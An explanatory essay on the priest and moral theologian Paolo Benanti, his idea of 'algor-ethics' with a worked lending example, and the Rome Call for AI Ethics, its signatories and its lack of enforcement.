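# Paolo Benanti's algor-ethics and Catholic engagement with AI governance

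## Who is Paolo Benanti, and on whose behalf does he speak?

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Catholic priest, Franciscan friar and moral theologian who specialises in the ethics of technology. Outside the Church he is known mainly for "algor-ethics", his name for an ethics built into the design of algorithms, and also for his part in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others signed in February 2020. He has sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI and chaired an Italian government commission on AI and the media. He has also advised a pope on AI, and journalists usually call him the Pope's AI adviser, though he is not known to hold an office with that title.

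### From engineering to theology

Benanti left university and a career in engineering in 1999 to enter the Third Order Regular of St Francis, a Franciscan order whose friars live in community under vows. He became a priest ten years later. In *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Shane Tews (2025) for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he said his superior had asked him to study ethics. He chose the ethics of technology for his doctorate because it combined his engineering background with his religious life.

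Benanti finished his thesis in 2012 at the Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuit university in Rome. Its English title is *The Cyborg: Body and Corporeality in the Age of the Posthuman*. A cyborg is a body joined to machine parts, and "posthuman" refers to the idea that technology may let people exceed the present limits of body and mind. The thesis won a prize for work in public and social ethics. Benanti told Tews that AI was central to the research, and that people were puzzled when he offered a course called "Theology and AI" in 2012.

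Benanti taught at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at Luiss, a private university in Rome, according to his speaker's biography for the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference* at the University of Notre Dame. Some interviewers still place him at the Gregorian. This matters because the Gregorian, unlike Luiss, answers to the Holy See, the Church's central government.

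### Offices and labels

Benanti's longest Vatican connection is with the Pontifical Academy for Life, which John Paul II founded in 1994 to study bioethics and related questions. The academy made him a corresponding member in 2018 to work on artificial intelligence. Pope Francis promoted him to ordinary member on 12 February 2021, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 12.02.2021* (2021).

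Under the academy's new statutes, ordinary members serve for five years, and the pope can reappoint them until they turn eighty (Holy See Press Office, *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). By that rule, Benanti's term ended in February 2026, the month Leo XIV signed the statutes, unless Leo renewed it, and it is unclear whether he did. The Lucy Institute lists Benanti as a member, but its biography is undated and may have been written before then. The statutes also bar members who take up a political office from using the academy's title until the office ends. That rule probably doesn't cover Benanti's Italian post as chair of an expert commission, which he took up in January 2024 according to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024).

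Benanti has a firmer position at the RenAIssance Foundation, where he is scientific director. He still held that title on 31 August 2026, the date of the foundation's *Paolo Benanti to join UNESCO roundtable on plural intelligences and agentic AI* (2026). Pope Francis set up the foundation in 2021 at the request of Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president, and housed it at the academy, according to *Vatican sets up AI foundation* (2021) from the Italian news agency ANSA. The foundation promotes the Rome Call, raises money for that work and encourages research on AI with universities, states and companies.

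"The Pope's AI adviser" is a looser kind of title. It had substance under Francis. When he was about to address the G7 leaders on AI in June 2024, Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol (2024) introduced Benanti to readers of the French newspaper *La Croix* as the theologian who had advised him on the subject. Since Francis's death in April 2025, however, the people who use the label have not agreed on which pope he advises:

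- The Austrian Catholic news agency, in Kathpress' *KI-Berater des Papstes*, called him Leo XIV's AI adviser in September 2026.
- The organisers of a Munich technology conference put it in the past tense in DLD's *Paolo Benanti*: he "was an advisor to Pope Francis".
- An Italian economics festival had him still advising Francis in its 2026 programme, in the Festival dell'Economia's *Paolo Benanti*.

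American universities prefer to call Benanti a "Vatican consultant", which is close to the title of an actual post, consultor. A consultor is an expert whom the pope appoints for five years to help a Vatican department, known as a dicastery (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Holy Father appoints new Consultors to the Dicastery*, 2026). Francis named Benanti a consultant to the Pontifical Council for Culture in November 2019. A five-year term would have ended in 2024, before Leo's election, and by then Francis had merged the council into a larger department.

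In May 2026 Leo XIV approved a commission on AI, with representatives from seven Vatican institutions, including the Academy for Life, and Cardinal Michael Czerny as coordinator for the first year. Benanti has no announced place on it. The department in charge, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, did not mention him in its announcement, *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), or in its account of the first meeting that June. So the only formal role he certainly holds under Leo is the one at the foundation. If he also advises the pope in person, he does so informally.

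When Tews asked Benanti when "you and the Vatican" had begun to take AI seriously, he replied that "the Vatican and I are two different entities." The same distinction applies to his work at the United Nations, where the Secretary-General picked him in October 2023 as one of 38 experts. The Holy See has its own delegation there, which spoke for the Church when the UN's new scientific panel on AI presented itself in June 2026 (Holy See Mission, 2026).

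Benanti's membership of the Church still shapes how he thinks. He told the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica that the Church and the Franciscans have lived through other great social and cultural transitions, and that belonging to them helps him see which parts of the present one are new.

### The techno-human condition

Benanti bases most of his writing about AI on the claim that people have always dealt with their surroundings through tools, so nobody can separate the history of the species from the history of the things it made. He calls this the techno-human condition, and it predates industry and computers. Archaeologists named the earliest human period, the Palaeolithic, after its stone tools.

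Benanti thinks people make tools because they experience more than their bodies can hold or express. He gives the example of a student who takes notes because a lecture contains more than memory can keep. His view reverses that of the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who described humans as deficient animals, poorly equipped by nature, who survive only by making up for what they lack. The example does little to settle the matter, since one could just as well follow Gehlen and call the notebook a remedy for bad memory. But the reversal does change the attitude toward technology. If tools only made up for a defect, a better-made human would not need them. Benanti sees tools as the expression of a surplus, so he can treat making them as part of being human and call technology a gift.

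Benanti treats language as the first great technology. He groups it with the book, the telephone and the fax machine rather than with institutions such as government or natural capacities such as sight. People had to build it before they could use it, it changes as they use it, and it has experts, guardians and abusers. He draws on the linguist Daniel Dor, who argues that a speaker gives a listener instructions for imagining something the listener has never experienced. This lets people talk about the past, the distant and the merely possible. It is how they developed law and a sense of moral duty, but it also lets them lie and invent enemies.

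Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky would object that the capacity for language is part of human biology, as sight is. If they are right, writing and printing are inventions in a way that speech is not, and the line Benanti draws from the first speakers to AI has a gap between speech and writing.

Benanti sees print as another case of a new form of language giving its users a new picture of reality. Following the historians Elizabeth Eisenstein and Alfred Crosby, he argues that printing not only copied words quickly but also accustomed Europeans to seeing the world as quantities. Maps turned space into measured distance, and mechanical clocks replaced hours that were longer in summer and shorter in winter with hours of fixed length. Those clocks appeared more than a century before Gutenberg, however, so print cannot be the whole cause.

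Benanti credits the computer's speed at solving differential equations with both the moon landing and the atomic bomb. Early machines had two weaknesses, slow execution and poor access to data. In 1944 the mathematician Herman Goldstine expected a difficult equation to take thirty minutes, including 28 minutes to cut punched cards. Benanti sees cloud computing, big data and AI as the result of seventy years of attempts to overcome these limits. He thinks the power that computers give people has shifted from power over matter in the twentieth century to power over other people, now that machines can handle language.

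Benanti is hard to place as either an opponent of AI or an enthusiast. In the interview that Kathpress reported, he said that the point was neither to condemn AI nor to idolise it. He says that whoever first picked up a club in a cave had to ask whether it was a tool or a weapon. He told Tews that no technology is good or bad in itself, but that every technology rearranges power once it enters a society, much as the site of a metro station determines who can get to the metro. A system that spots mouldy beans in a coffee roastery could also choose which patients an emergency room treats. He can therefore object to a particular use without objecting to AI itself. He told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by the Jesuit magazine America, that regulating AI means keeping it compatible with democracy, not necessarily limiting its development.

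He also thinks that technical standards leave out the most important question, which is what a technology should be used for. An engineer can certify a car's brakes and publish the design, but the driver still has to decide where to go. Good design doesn't make a weapon less dangerous. Benanti calls questions about purpose "sapiential", meaning that they require wisdom as well as expertise, and he believes that religious traditions can help answer them.

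### The principles of Catholic social teaching

Benanti's own tradition contributes Catholic social teaching, the doctrine on society and the economy that popes have developed since Leo XIII wrote on industrial labour in 1891. In 2026 the Italian news site Decode39 published *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, an interview with Benanti about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In it he went through the teaching's five main principles and gave an AI example for three of them.

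- Human dignity is the worth that all people have simply as people, whatever they can do or produce. Benanti's example is automated surveillance and psychological profiling, which he regards as a question of freedom and not of privacy.
- The universal destination of goods is the teaching that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, so that private property carries duties to others. Benanti extends it to data, platforms and digital infrastructure, which a few private companies should not treat as theirs alone.
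- Subsidiarity means that higher authorities should leave to families, towns and associations what these can do for themselves, and support them in doing it. Benanti takes it to require real democratic control over algorithmic decisions that affect a community.
- The common good is the set of social conditions in which people, singly and together, can flourish. Benanti gave no example under this name, but he did say that AI systems already shape access to work, information, justice and health care.
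- Solidarity is the duty to treat the good of others, above all the weakest, as one's own responsibility. Here too he offered no example; the nearest thing in the interview is his warning that imbalances of power become harder to correct with every year that passes without adequate governance.

He uses subsidiarity loosely. A national parliament could provide the democratic control he asks for and still make a decision that should have been left to a town.

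He had said more about dignity to Tews the year before. One of its core elements, he said, is the ability to determine the course of one's own life, and a system that predicts behaviour can also steer it. He does not object to a machine that nudges a diabetic to take insulin, since the patient can knowingly accept that help. Steering becomes much more serious when it affects where people live or work. Benanti asks whether they need a "cognitive right" to know that they are dealing with a machine that tends to influence them.

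### How much authority each kind of statement carries

The five principles are Church doctrine, but the applications to data platforms and profiling, as just stated, are Benanti's. Catholics can tell the two apart by a fairly clear order of precedence.

The encyclical ranks highest among the Vatican's texts on AI. It is a letter in which the pope himself teaches the whole Church, and Catholics owe such teaching what the Second Vatican Council called a religious submission of mind and will, even when the pope does not claim to speak infallibly. This obligation does not apply equally to every sentence, because popes also use encyclicals to describe facts and recommend policies, and Catholics may disagree with those in good conscience.

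*Antiqua et Nova*, the January 2025 doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, ranks lower. Two cardinals, the heads of the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education, signed it, and Pope Francis approved it (Periódico Avenida, 2025). His approval gives the note a share in papal teaching authority, but it is still the work of two departments and not the pope.

The Academy for Life has a mainly scientific task under its statutes and does not teach in this sense. Its members may belong to any religion, provided they undertake to defend human life and dignity as the Church understands them. Asked about Catholics who want only members in line with Church teaching, its president, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, described it as a place of study and dialogue in Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. The Rome Call is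 not teaching in this sense either, so Catholics who dispute a line of it do not, by that alone, depart from doctrine. Benanti told Tews that its sponsors deliberately avoided the name "Vatican Call" because they wanted a text that people of any belief could accept.

Benanti is a priest and the pope listens to him, but his opinions as an adviser have only the authority of the reasons behind them. He seems to see much the same order of authority. He told Decode39 that in *Magnifica Humanitas* the Church's highest teaching authority had adopted what the Holy See's academic and diplomatic institutions had already worked out, and had raised it to universal teaching. He has a stake in this account, since he counts his own work at the foundation as part of what led to the text. The place to look for the Church's position on who should control data is Leo's text, and Benanti is one well-placed interpreter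 of it.

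## What is algor-ethics, and can moral values be put into a form machines can use?

Benanti coined "algor-ethics" from "algorithm" and "ethics". He has used the word for at least three projects: turning moral values into something a computer can calculate, settling ethical requirements while engineers are still designing a system, and asking what the system is for. A machine can use a moral value once somebody has expressed it as a number, but choosing the number requires a moral judgement that the machine can't supply.

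### Where the word comes from

Benanti gave the talk *Algor-Ethics* (2018) at TEDxRoma in May of that year. Its published summary describes a universal language that would make moral value understandable to a machine and keep the machine at the service of people. His book *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: Between Algor-ethics and Algocracy") came out the same year. In *Algorethics at the UN* (2023), the campaign behind the Rome Call explains algor-ethics as the opposite of algocracy, or rule by algorithm. The campaign also says he first used the word in the book, but the talk came first unless the book was published before May.

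Pope Francis adopted the word "algor-ethics" on 14 November 2019, in an address to a Vatican conference on protecting children online (*Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"*, 2019). After praising the use of algorithms to find and remove illegal images, he asked computer engineers to commit themselves to developing algorithms ethically, and called this a new field of ethics.

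Three months later, Francis went further in a speech that Archbishop Paglia read for him in February 2020, on the day the Rome Call was first signed. He argued that society cannot simply rely on the moral sense of the people who design algorithms, and that it also needs intermediate bodies to represent users and educators. He now described the aim of algor-ethics as competent and shared checking of the processes that bring people and machines together.

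Writing in the Catholic newspaper *Avvenire* after Pope Francis died, Benanti (2025) credited him with introducing the concept of algor-ethics and the Rome Call with giving it concrete form. Benanti has also said he was lucky that the pope made the word famous.

### Three meanings

The first meaning is the most technical. Machines work on numbers rather than the values people perceive, so Benanti wants a language that can "transform moral value into something calculable" (quoted in Heuer, 2025, *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*). In an interview for the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's podcast, Elizabeth Renieris asked him how this differs from AI ethics (*Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*). He replied that a machine that can refuse someone a loan or affect a trial has to do more than execute code. In his view, moral law must become computable, so that people write it and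 the machine carries it out.

Not all of Benanti's examples fit that definition. A self-driving car comes closest. A passenger used to Roman traffic might be bored by a ride that terrifies someone else, so the car needs a setting for comfort as well as one for safety. In his bank example, the software doesn't calculate a moral value. It shows a refused applicant what would have changed the decision, instead of a table of 5,000 data points from which the applicant would learn nothing. If it shows that 2,000 in the account would have been enough, and the applicant has 2,500, there is an error in the data. If a different postcode would have been enough, there is a bias.

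The bank is a better example of ethics by design, Benanti's second meaning, in which developers decide on ethical requirements at the start instead of checking for them afterwards. He has made several practical suggestions:

- Programmers who share code on sites such as GitHub could add a folder of ethical documentation. The authors of image-recognition software might state there that they don't want anyone to use it to pilot an attack drone.
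- Training data could come with a data sheet listing its limits, as a hydraulic pump does.
- Companies could run an "ethical triage" before they deploy a system, with set questions like those a doctor asks in an emergency room.

Nobody has to turn a value into a number to do any of this.

The third meaning concerns the ends technology should serve, which Benanti thinks good engineering doesn't settle. He ended a 2023 paper on that theme, written for a meeting of Jewish, Christian and Muslim representatives, by calling for algor-ethics. So in that paper the word has to include public argument about where technology should take people.

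In a Notre Dame lecture, *Algorethics, Potentiality and Challenges in the Age of AI* (ThinkND), Benanti told the story of Robert Moses, the New York planner who is supposed to have built parkway bridges too low for buses so that people without cars could not reach Jones Beach. Benanti acknowledged that critics dispute the story. If it is true, the bridges worked as Moses intended, and better engineering would not have helped people who depended on the bus. Benanti thinks an if-then rule in software can distribute power in the same way.

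A military targeting system shows how the three meanings differ. Its developers could program it to heavily penalize civilian deaths, test it thoroughly, document its limits and require an officer to approve every strike. This would satisfy the first two meanings without anyone having decided whether the army should have the weapon.

### A worked example

The bank also makes a good test of whether a moral value can become a number. The figures here are invented for illustration.

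Suppose a lender gains 10 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 90 on every default. The average return on a loan is 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, where *p* is the chance of default. That is positive only when *p* is below 10%, so a lender that cares only about money refuses everyone above that limit. Among applicants with a 20% risk of default, it turns away four people who would have repaid for every one who would have defaulted.

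Now the lender puts a moral cost of 30 on refusing someone who would have repaid. A refusal then costs 30(1 − *p*) on average, and the lender should approve the loan whenever

10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* > −30(1 − *p*).

This works out as *p* < 40/130, or about 31%. For an applicant with a 20% risk, approval loses the lender 10 on average but avoids an expected moral cost of 24. The financial and moral rules give opposite answers between 10% and 31%, and the lender sends those cases to a loan officer.

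With the number, the lender's policy is written down, so a regulator can inspect it, a rejected applicant can challenge it and the lender can work out what it costs. The original software in effect gave the moral consideration a weight of zero, and nobody had to defend that choice.

Someone has to choose the moral cost of 30, and nothing in the arithmetic favours it over 10, which would put the limit at about 18%, or 60, which would put it at about 44%. The number also covers only one kind of harm. Default can ruin a borrower, and if the lender adds a moral cost of 30 for that as well, the limit falls to 25%. Having a human loan officer decide does not by itself solve the problem, because an officer who knows no more about the applicant than the software did can only apply a private estimate of the same moral cost.

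Francis's intermediate bodies are one answer to who should choose. Aarti Singh, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a more technical answer in ThinkND's *AI Ethics by Design*, a public conversation with Benanti. She said that algorithms need a metric, so an algorithm can include a principle only if a committee can agree on how to measure it. She suggested getting the metric from the people affected or inferring it from people's past decisions. Inferring it is risky in lending, where past decisions may contain the prejudice that the moral cost is meant to correct.

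Benanti's answer was to look for shared principles instead of shared values. He pointed out that he values marriage as a Catholic but is not married, so even people who hold the same value act on it differently. He thinks almost everyone could accept a principle such as "minimise the damage" for a car that cannot avoid a crash. Even if they did, someone would still have to decide how much each kind of damage counts, which is the problem of the 30 again.

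### Machines that doubt

Benanti's most distinctive proposal is that machines should doubt their own answers. In an interview with Agasso (2024) for the newspaper *La Stampa*, he named doubt as the first value to put into AI, ahead of mercy and equality. By mercy he meant that a person's recorded misfortunes, such as an old loan default, should not determine that person's future. He complained that ChatGPT always gives an answer, and elsewhere he contrasted Google with Socrates, who knew that he did not know.

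Benanti's model is an insulin pump that estimates how reliable its readings are and contacts a doctor when that estimate falls below a threshold.

Benanti told Singh he would extend this to other work by letting a machine act alone on a series of steps if it completed the whole series without error 99% of the time. If errors are independent, a machine that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To meet Benanti's standard, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. He wants a "coexistence map" that divides tasks into those a machine can do alone, those it can do under supervision and those that stay with people. Supervisors also need enough time to act. He gave the example of a self-driving car that gives a driver who is watching Netflix about a second to take back control.

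Singh thought a fixed target of 99% was counterproductive and would instead compare the machine with whatever people do now. Her institute has built a tool that estimates hurricane damage from drone footage, and even a crude estimate helps emergency managers who would otherwise have no information that early. Singh's rule seems better where help is scarce. Benanti's is safer where a competent person is already available and a mistake can't be undone.

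MIT Technology Review reported a separate but similar-sounding proposal by Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI. He wanted to build uncertainty into algorithms because people want incompatible things, and a single mathematical goal hides the conflict. One method was a partial ordering, in which the programmer leaves some preferences unstated. The system might rank friendly soldiers and friendly civilians above enemy soldiers without ranking the first two against each other. The other was an uncertain ordering, in which the system holds several complete rankings and gives each a probability. With either method, the system can offer people several options. A medical system might present one treatment that prolongs life, one that reduces suffering and one that costs least.

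The loan example involves uncertainty about what to aim for, as in Eckersley's system, rather than uncertainty about the facts, as in Benanti's pump. The software may be entirely right that an applicant has a 20% risk of default, and a confidence threshold like the pump's would never send that case to a human. The case goes to a human because people disagree about how much harm a wrongful refusal does.

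Recent research suggests that developers can give language models more of the factual kind of doubt, but that it doesn't arise automatically. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blamed the usual way of scoring models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by guessing. They proposed telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains. The money-only lender follows the same rule, with 90 lost for every 10 gained.

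A comparison OpenAI published alongside the paper shows how much this can matter. On a test of factual questions, one of its models declined to answer 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. An older model declined only 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. Their shares of right answers were nearly the same, at 22% for the first model and 24% for the older one.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found less encouraging results in *AbstentionBench* (2025). They gave 20 models questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the figures may be out of date.

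The OpenAI result is good news for Benanti, because it shows that what he asked for in 2024 depends at least partly on what developers choose to reward. But developers can train a model to doubt a date or a diagnosis because they can check the answer afterwards, and they have no answer key for the moral harm of refusing a loan.

### Is it the wrong word, or just a new one?

In *Oltre l'algoritmo*, the philosopher Filippo Pianca (2022) argues that joining "algorithm" to "ethics" is doubtful and insufficient. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, like a recipe, and a program is one version of it in code. Pianca doubts that the procedure is the right thing to call ethical, because companies sell programs and hospitals use them. He considers the pairing insufficient because the people who write the code and those who use it also make moral choices. He then asks whether calling a program ethical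 makes any more sense than calling a screwdriver or a rifle ethical.

Pianca criticizes "artificial morality", the attempt to build machines that reason about right and wrong, which some supporters hope will do so better than people. He thinks this ambition comes from a feeling that humans are morally out of date, and he fears that people will learn to use computers to avoid responsibility. He never discusses algor-ethics, and he cites Benanti twice without criticism, once to support his own view that talking about technology means talking about human beings.

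Much of the criticism doesn't apply to algor-ethics as Benanti usually explains it. He told Agasso that nobody can educate an AI morally, because it is not a personal subject. Ethics by design also covers the coding and use that Pianca says the word "algor-ethics" leaves out. Pianca concedes in a footnote that choosing an algorithm's criteria and parameters is never neutral and is open to ethical judgement, and the 30 in the loan example is such a parameter. Pianca's argument does count against Benanti's looser statements, such as his remark to Renieris that a machine must "understand" ethical values. The lending software subtracts 30 without understanding why refusing a good borrower is wrong.

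A simpler complaint is that algor-ethics only renames work others were already doing. This is mostly true of its content. The first meaning overlaps with value alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems act on human values, and with machine ethics, which Pianca traces to the early 2000s. Others share the second meaning too, including Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk who runs an ethics centre at MIT and who argued for "ethics by design" on the same podcast as Benanti. Philosophers of technology have long been concerned with the third.

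Benanti told his Notre Dame audience that algor-ethics is "not a new ethics" but a new chapter of the old one. The term is useful because a pope can use it in a speech, whereas few people outside computer science will ever discuss value alignment. But it now covers three tasks of very different difficulty, so a company can document its data carefully, call the result algor-ethics and never ask whether it should have built the product.

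### Leo XIV's objection

In September 2025, Leo XIV told the Pontifical Academy of Theology that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI is not enough, and that ethics has to rest on an anthropological vision, meaning an account of what a human being is (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to Participants in the Seminar*, 2025). This looks like a criticism from inside the Church, but the remark took up only a few lines, the seminar was about creation and the environment, and Leo mentioned neither Benanti nor algor-ethics.

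Tommaso Scandroglio (2025), in *Leone XIV*, an opinion piece for a conservative Catholic news site, took the pope to mean that facts come before judgements. Just as a gardener has to know what a plant is before deciding that water is good for it, we have to know what people are before judging what AI does to them. Benanti could agree with that much, because he too starts from an account of human beings, the techno-human condition. Anyone who thinks algor-ethics is finished once the values are calculable would find Leo's point harder to answer.

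The official English version of the address has "inherent dignity", but the Italian text has *dignità infinita*, infinite dignity. No finite number in the loan example could represent that, and an infinite one would oblige the lender to approve all applicants, even those certain to default. The 30 can therefore measure only the harm that a refusal does. The lender has to respect the applicant's dignity in some other way, for instance by never using certain information, or by giving every rejected applicant a reason and someone to appeal to.

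## What did the Rome Call commit its signatories to, and how has Church teaching gone beyond it?

The signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics made very few commitments that anyone could check. They endorsed six principles and said they wished to promote them together, but the Call set no inspections, deadlines or penalties. Leo XIV's later encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* has more authority for Catholics and addresses subjects the Call leaves out, above all the power of those who own and finance AI.

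### What is in the text

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long and has three parts, on ethics, education and rights. The ethics part rests on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and doesn't quote Scripture. It holds that real technical progress must include every human being, serve the good of each person and of humankind, and care for the planet. It mentions AI's use in sustainable food systems, probably because the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, was among the first signatories. It also requires that people know when they are interacting with a machine, which is the closest the document comes to a plain rule.

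The education part calls for curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, offline services for elderly people as society goes digital, and AI tools that help people with disabilities learn. Most of this is work for schools and governments, so Microsoft and IBM could sign it without having to do much.

The rights part is more demanding. It introduces a "duty of explanation", which would cover an automated system's purpose as well as its criteria. In the loan example, if the lender explained its criteria, a refused applicant would learn that a 20% risk of default was above the limit. If the lender also explained the system's purpose, the applicant would learn whether the lender set that limit for profit alone or gave some weight to the harm of refusing a good borrower. But the signatories wrote only that it would be "essential to consider some form of" this duty, so they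 did not accept it outright.

Facial recognition is the only technology that the Rome Call's section on rights singles out. The signatories wanted new regulation to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles for advanced technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, and they gave facial recognition as an example. They didn't ask for a ban on it or for limits on who may use it.

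It is hard to tell how much of this Benanti wrote, because the text names no author, but it does use his term. The signatories called for an "algor-ethical" vision from the start of each algorithm's development, by which they meant ethics by design, one of the meanings Benanti gives the term. A few lines later they defined algor-ethics more loosely, as "the ethical use of AI". The only contribution Benanti mentioned when he spoke to Decode39 was his work at the RenAIssance Foundation, which did not exist until 2021, so that work involved promoting the Call, not drafting it.

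### Two versions of the same promise

The campaign that promotes the Call has rewritten the six principles for its website, in the Rome Call's *The call*.

| Principle | Text signed in 2020 | Campaign's website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Systems must "in principle" be explainable | Systems must be understandable to all |
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit and develop | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
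| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy |

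The biggest change is to transparency. "In principle" in the signed text could mean that explainability is the rule, or only that an explanation is possible in theory. When the Call came out, Fortune (2020) pointed out that some of the most effective machine-learning algorithms are extremely hard for people to interpret. A company could sell one of these under the looser reading, but not if the system had to be understandable to all, a standard that hardly any large language model would meet.

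The website's version of responsibility is also stronger, because it requires someone to answer for each outcome, though it doesn't specify who. Its version of inclusion is weaker. A medical system that only rich hospitals can afford might treat all its patients without discrimination and still fail the signed version, under which everyone should benefit.

The campaign has also changed what signing means. In 2020 the sponsors expressed "their desire to work together" to promote the principles, but according to the website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them. The campaign prints the signed text and the simplified principles together in the Pontifical Academy for Life's brochure *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, without mentioning the difference. Other organisations now repeat the simplified wording. The *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) from Religions for Peace, an interfaith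 organisation, lists "understandable to all" among the principles of algor-ethics.

Neither version provides for an audit, a duty to report or a sanction. In the original press release, which the Rome Call campaign reposted as *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Archbishop Paglia told companies at the signing that their engagement would affect their costs and how they develop and distribute products. He may have hoped so, but nothing in the text obliges a company to spend anything. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, more accurately described the Call in the same release as a step in promoting a "conversation".

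### Who has signed

The Call has spread further among religions than among the companies that build the most capable AI. Representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam signed it at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Francis received them that day and already took a firmer position than any in the Call. L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023) reports that he told them nobody should entrust a decision about a person's life and future to an algorithm.

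Asian religions joined the Rome Call in Hiroshima in July 2024, at a meeting that the Holy See Press Office announced in *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The Rome Call campaign counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. Benanti presented an addendum there on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material), which was hardly discussed publicly when the Call was written. The choice of Hiroshima linked AI to the atomic bomb, whose makers had lost control over its use.

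The network equipment maker Cisco signed the Rome Call in April 2024, followed by the chip designer Qualcomm in June 2025 and the business software company Salesforce later that year. In November 2026 the Academy for Life signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Islamic organisation, to cooperate on AI ethics and interreligious dialogue. The campaign does not present this as a new signature. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life Sign MoU* reported an earlier memorandum between the two bodies.

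Fortune noted in 2020 that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed the Rome Call. They probably still haven't, and neither, probably, have OpenAI and Anthropic. When Benanti told Decode39 in 2026 how the Call had grown, the companies he named were Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce, and he would hardly have left out the developer of a leading model if one had joined.

### Has it changed what companies do?

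Microsoft and IBM already professed the principles they endorsed in the Rome Call. In 2018 Microsoft published six principles of its own: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each matches one of the Call's six. IBM has acknowledged that the Call's principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency.

A better test of the Call is whether it led a signatory to do something it would not otherwise have done. The most promising case is facial recognition, which IBM and Microsoft both limited in June 2020, less than four months after the signing. But the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better than the Call does. During those protests, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology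 to American police departments until there was a national law. Amazon, which hadn't signed the Call, suspended police use of its own system for a year in the same week. Microsoft had also been asking for laws on facial recognition since 2018.

IBM's own account also offers little evidence that the Call changed its practices. In a statement FAO published for the Call's first anniversary, Dario Gil, then IBM's director of research, listed a central governance framework, risk assessments, staff training and open-source toolkits. He presented these as signs of IBM's commitment and did not attribute them to the Call. IBM had released its toolkit for detecting bias in 2018, before it signed the Call in 2020.

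This record leaves the Call open to the charge of ethics washing, or using ethical declarations to look responsible and avoid legislation. The Italian philosopher Daniela Tafani has argued that technology companies prefer ethics to law because nobody can enforce an ethical principle against them. The Call fits her description in one respect, since a company gets a Vatican ceremony and a moral endorsement but faces no penalty if it breaks its word.

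The Call's defenders can reply that its signatories asked for regulation, writing that values, principles "and in some cases, legal regulations" are indispensable. That would be odd in a document meant to prevent regulation. The signatories also left companies off their list of who should agree on the principles, though they included politicians, UN agencies, researchers and non-governmental organisations. This is a fair answer to the claim that the Call was a trick, but a weaker one to Tafani, because a company can favour regulation in general and still lobby against each bill.

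Another defence of the Call is that it brings competitors together, as it did with Microsoft and IBM. But the Vatican had other ways of doing this. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo launches an AI commission*, reported that Vatican representatives had met privately for years with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco. The Call has the advantage of being public, so an employee or a journalist can hold a signatory to it. This is useful, though less so than having an inspector.

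### From principles to doctrine

The Rome Call says that machines may behave like rational actors but are "in no way human". *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, supplies some of the reasoning that the Call left out. According to the note, people who compare human and artificial intelligence often assume that the word "intelligence" means the same thing in both cases. In a human being, it says, intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas in AI the word describes the performance of tasks.

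The departments concluded that, because only people are fully moral agents, those who make decisions with AI must remain responsible for those decisions, and someone must be accountable at each stage of the process. This is more specific than the Call's request that designers and deployers act responsibly. Leo later cited the note's paragraphs on design and accountability in his encyclical.

The Vatican also made binding rules for itself. Since January 2025, guidelines for Vatican City have required disclosure of AI-generated content and banned uses of AI that conflict with the Church's mission. According to Gioino, they also set up a five-member commission to oversee compliance. The Vatican had never asked Microsoft or IBM to accept this kind of supervision.

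The larger commission that Leo approved in May 2026 helps Vatican institutions share information and work together on AI. It also sets policy for the use of AI inside the Holy See, but it has no power over companies.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

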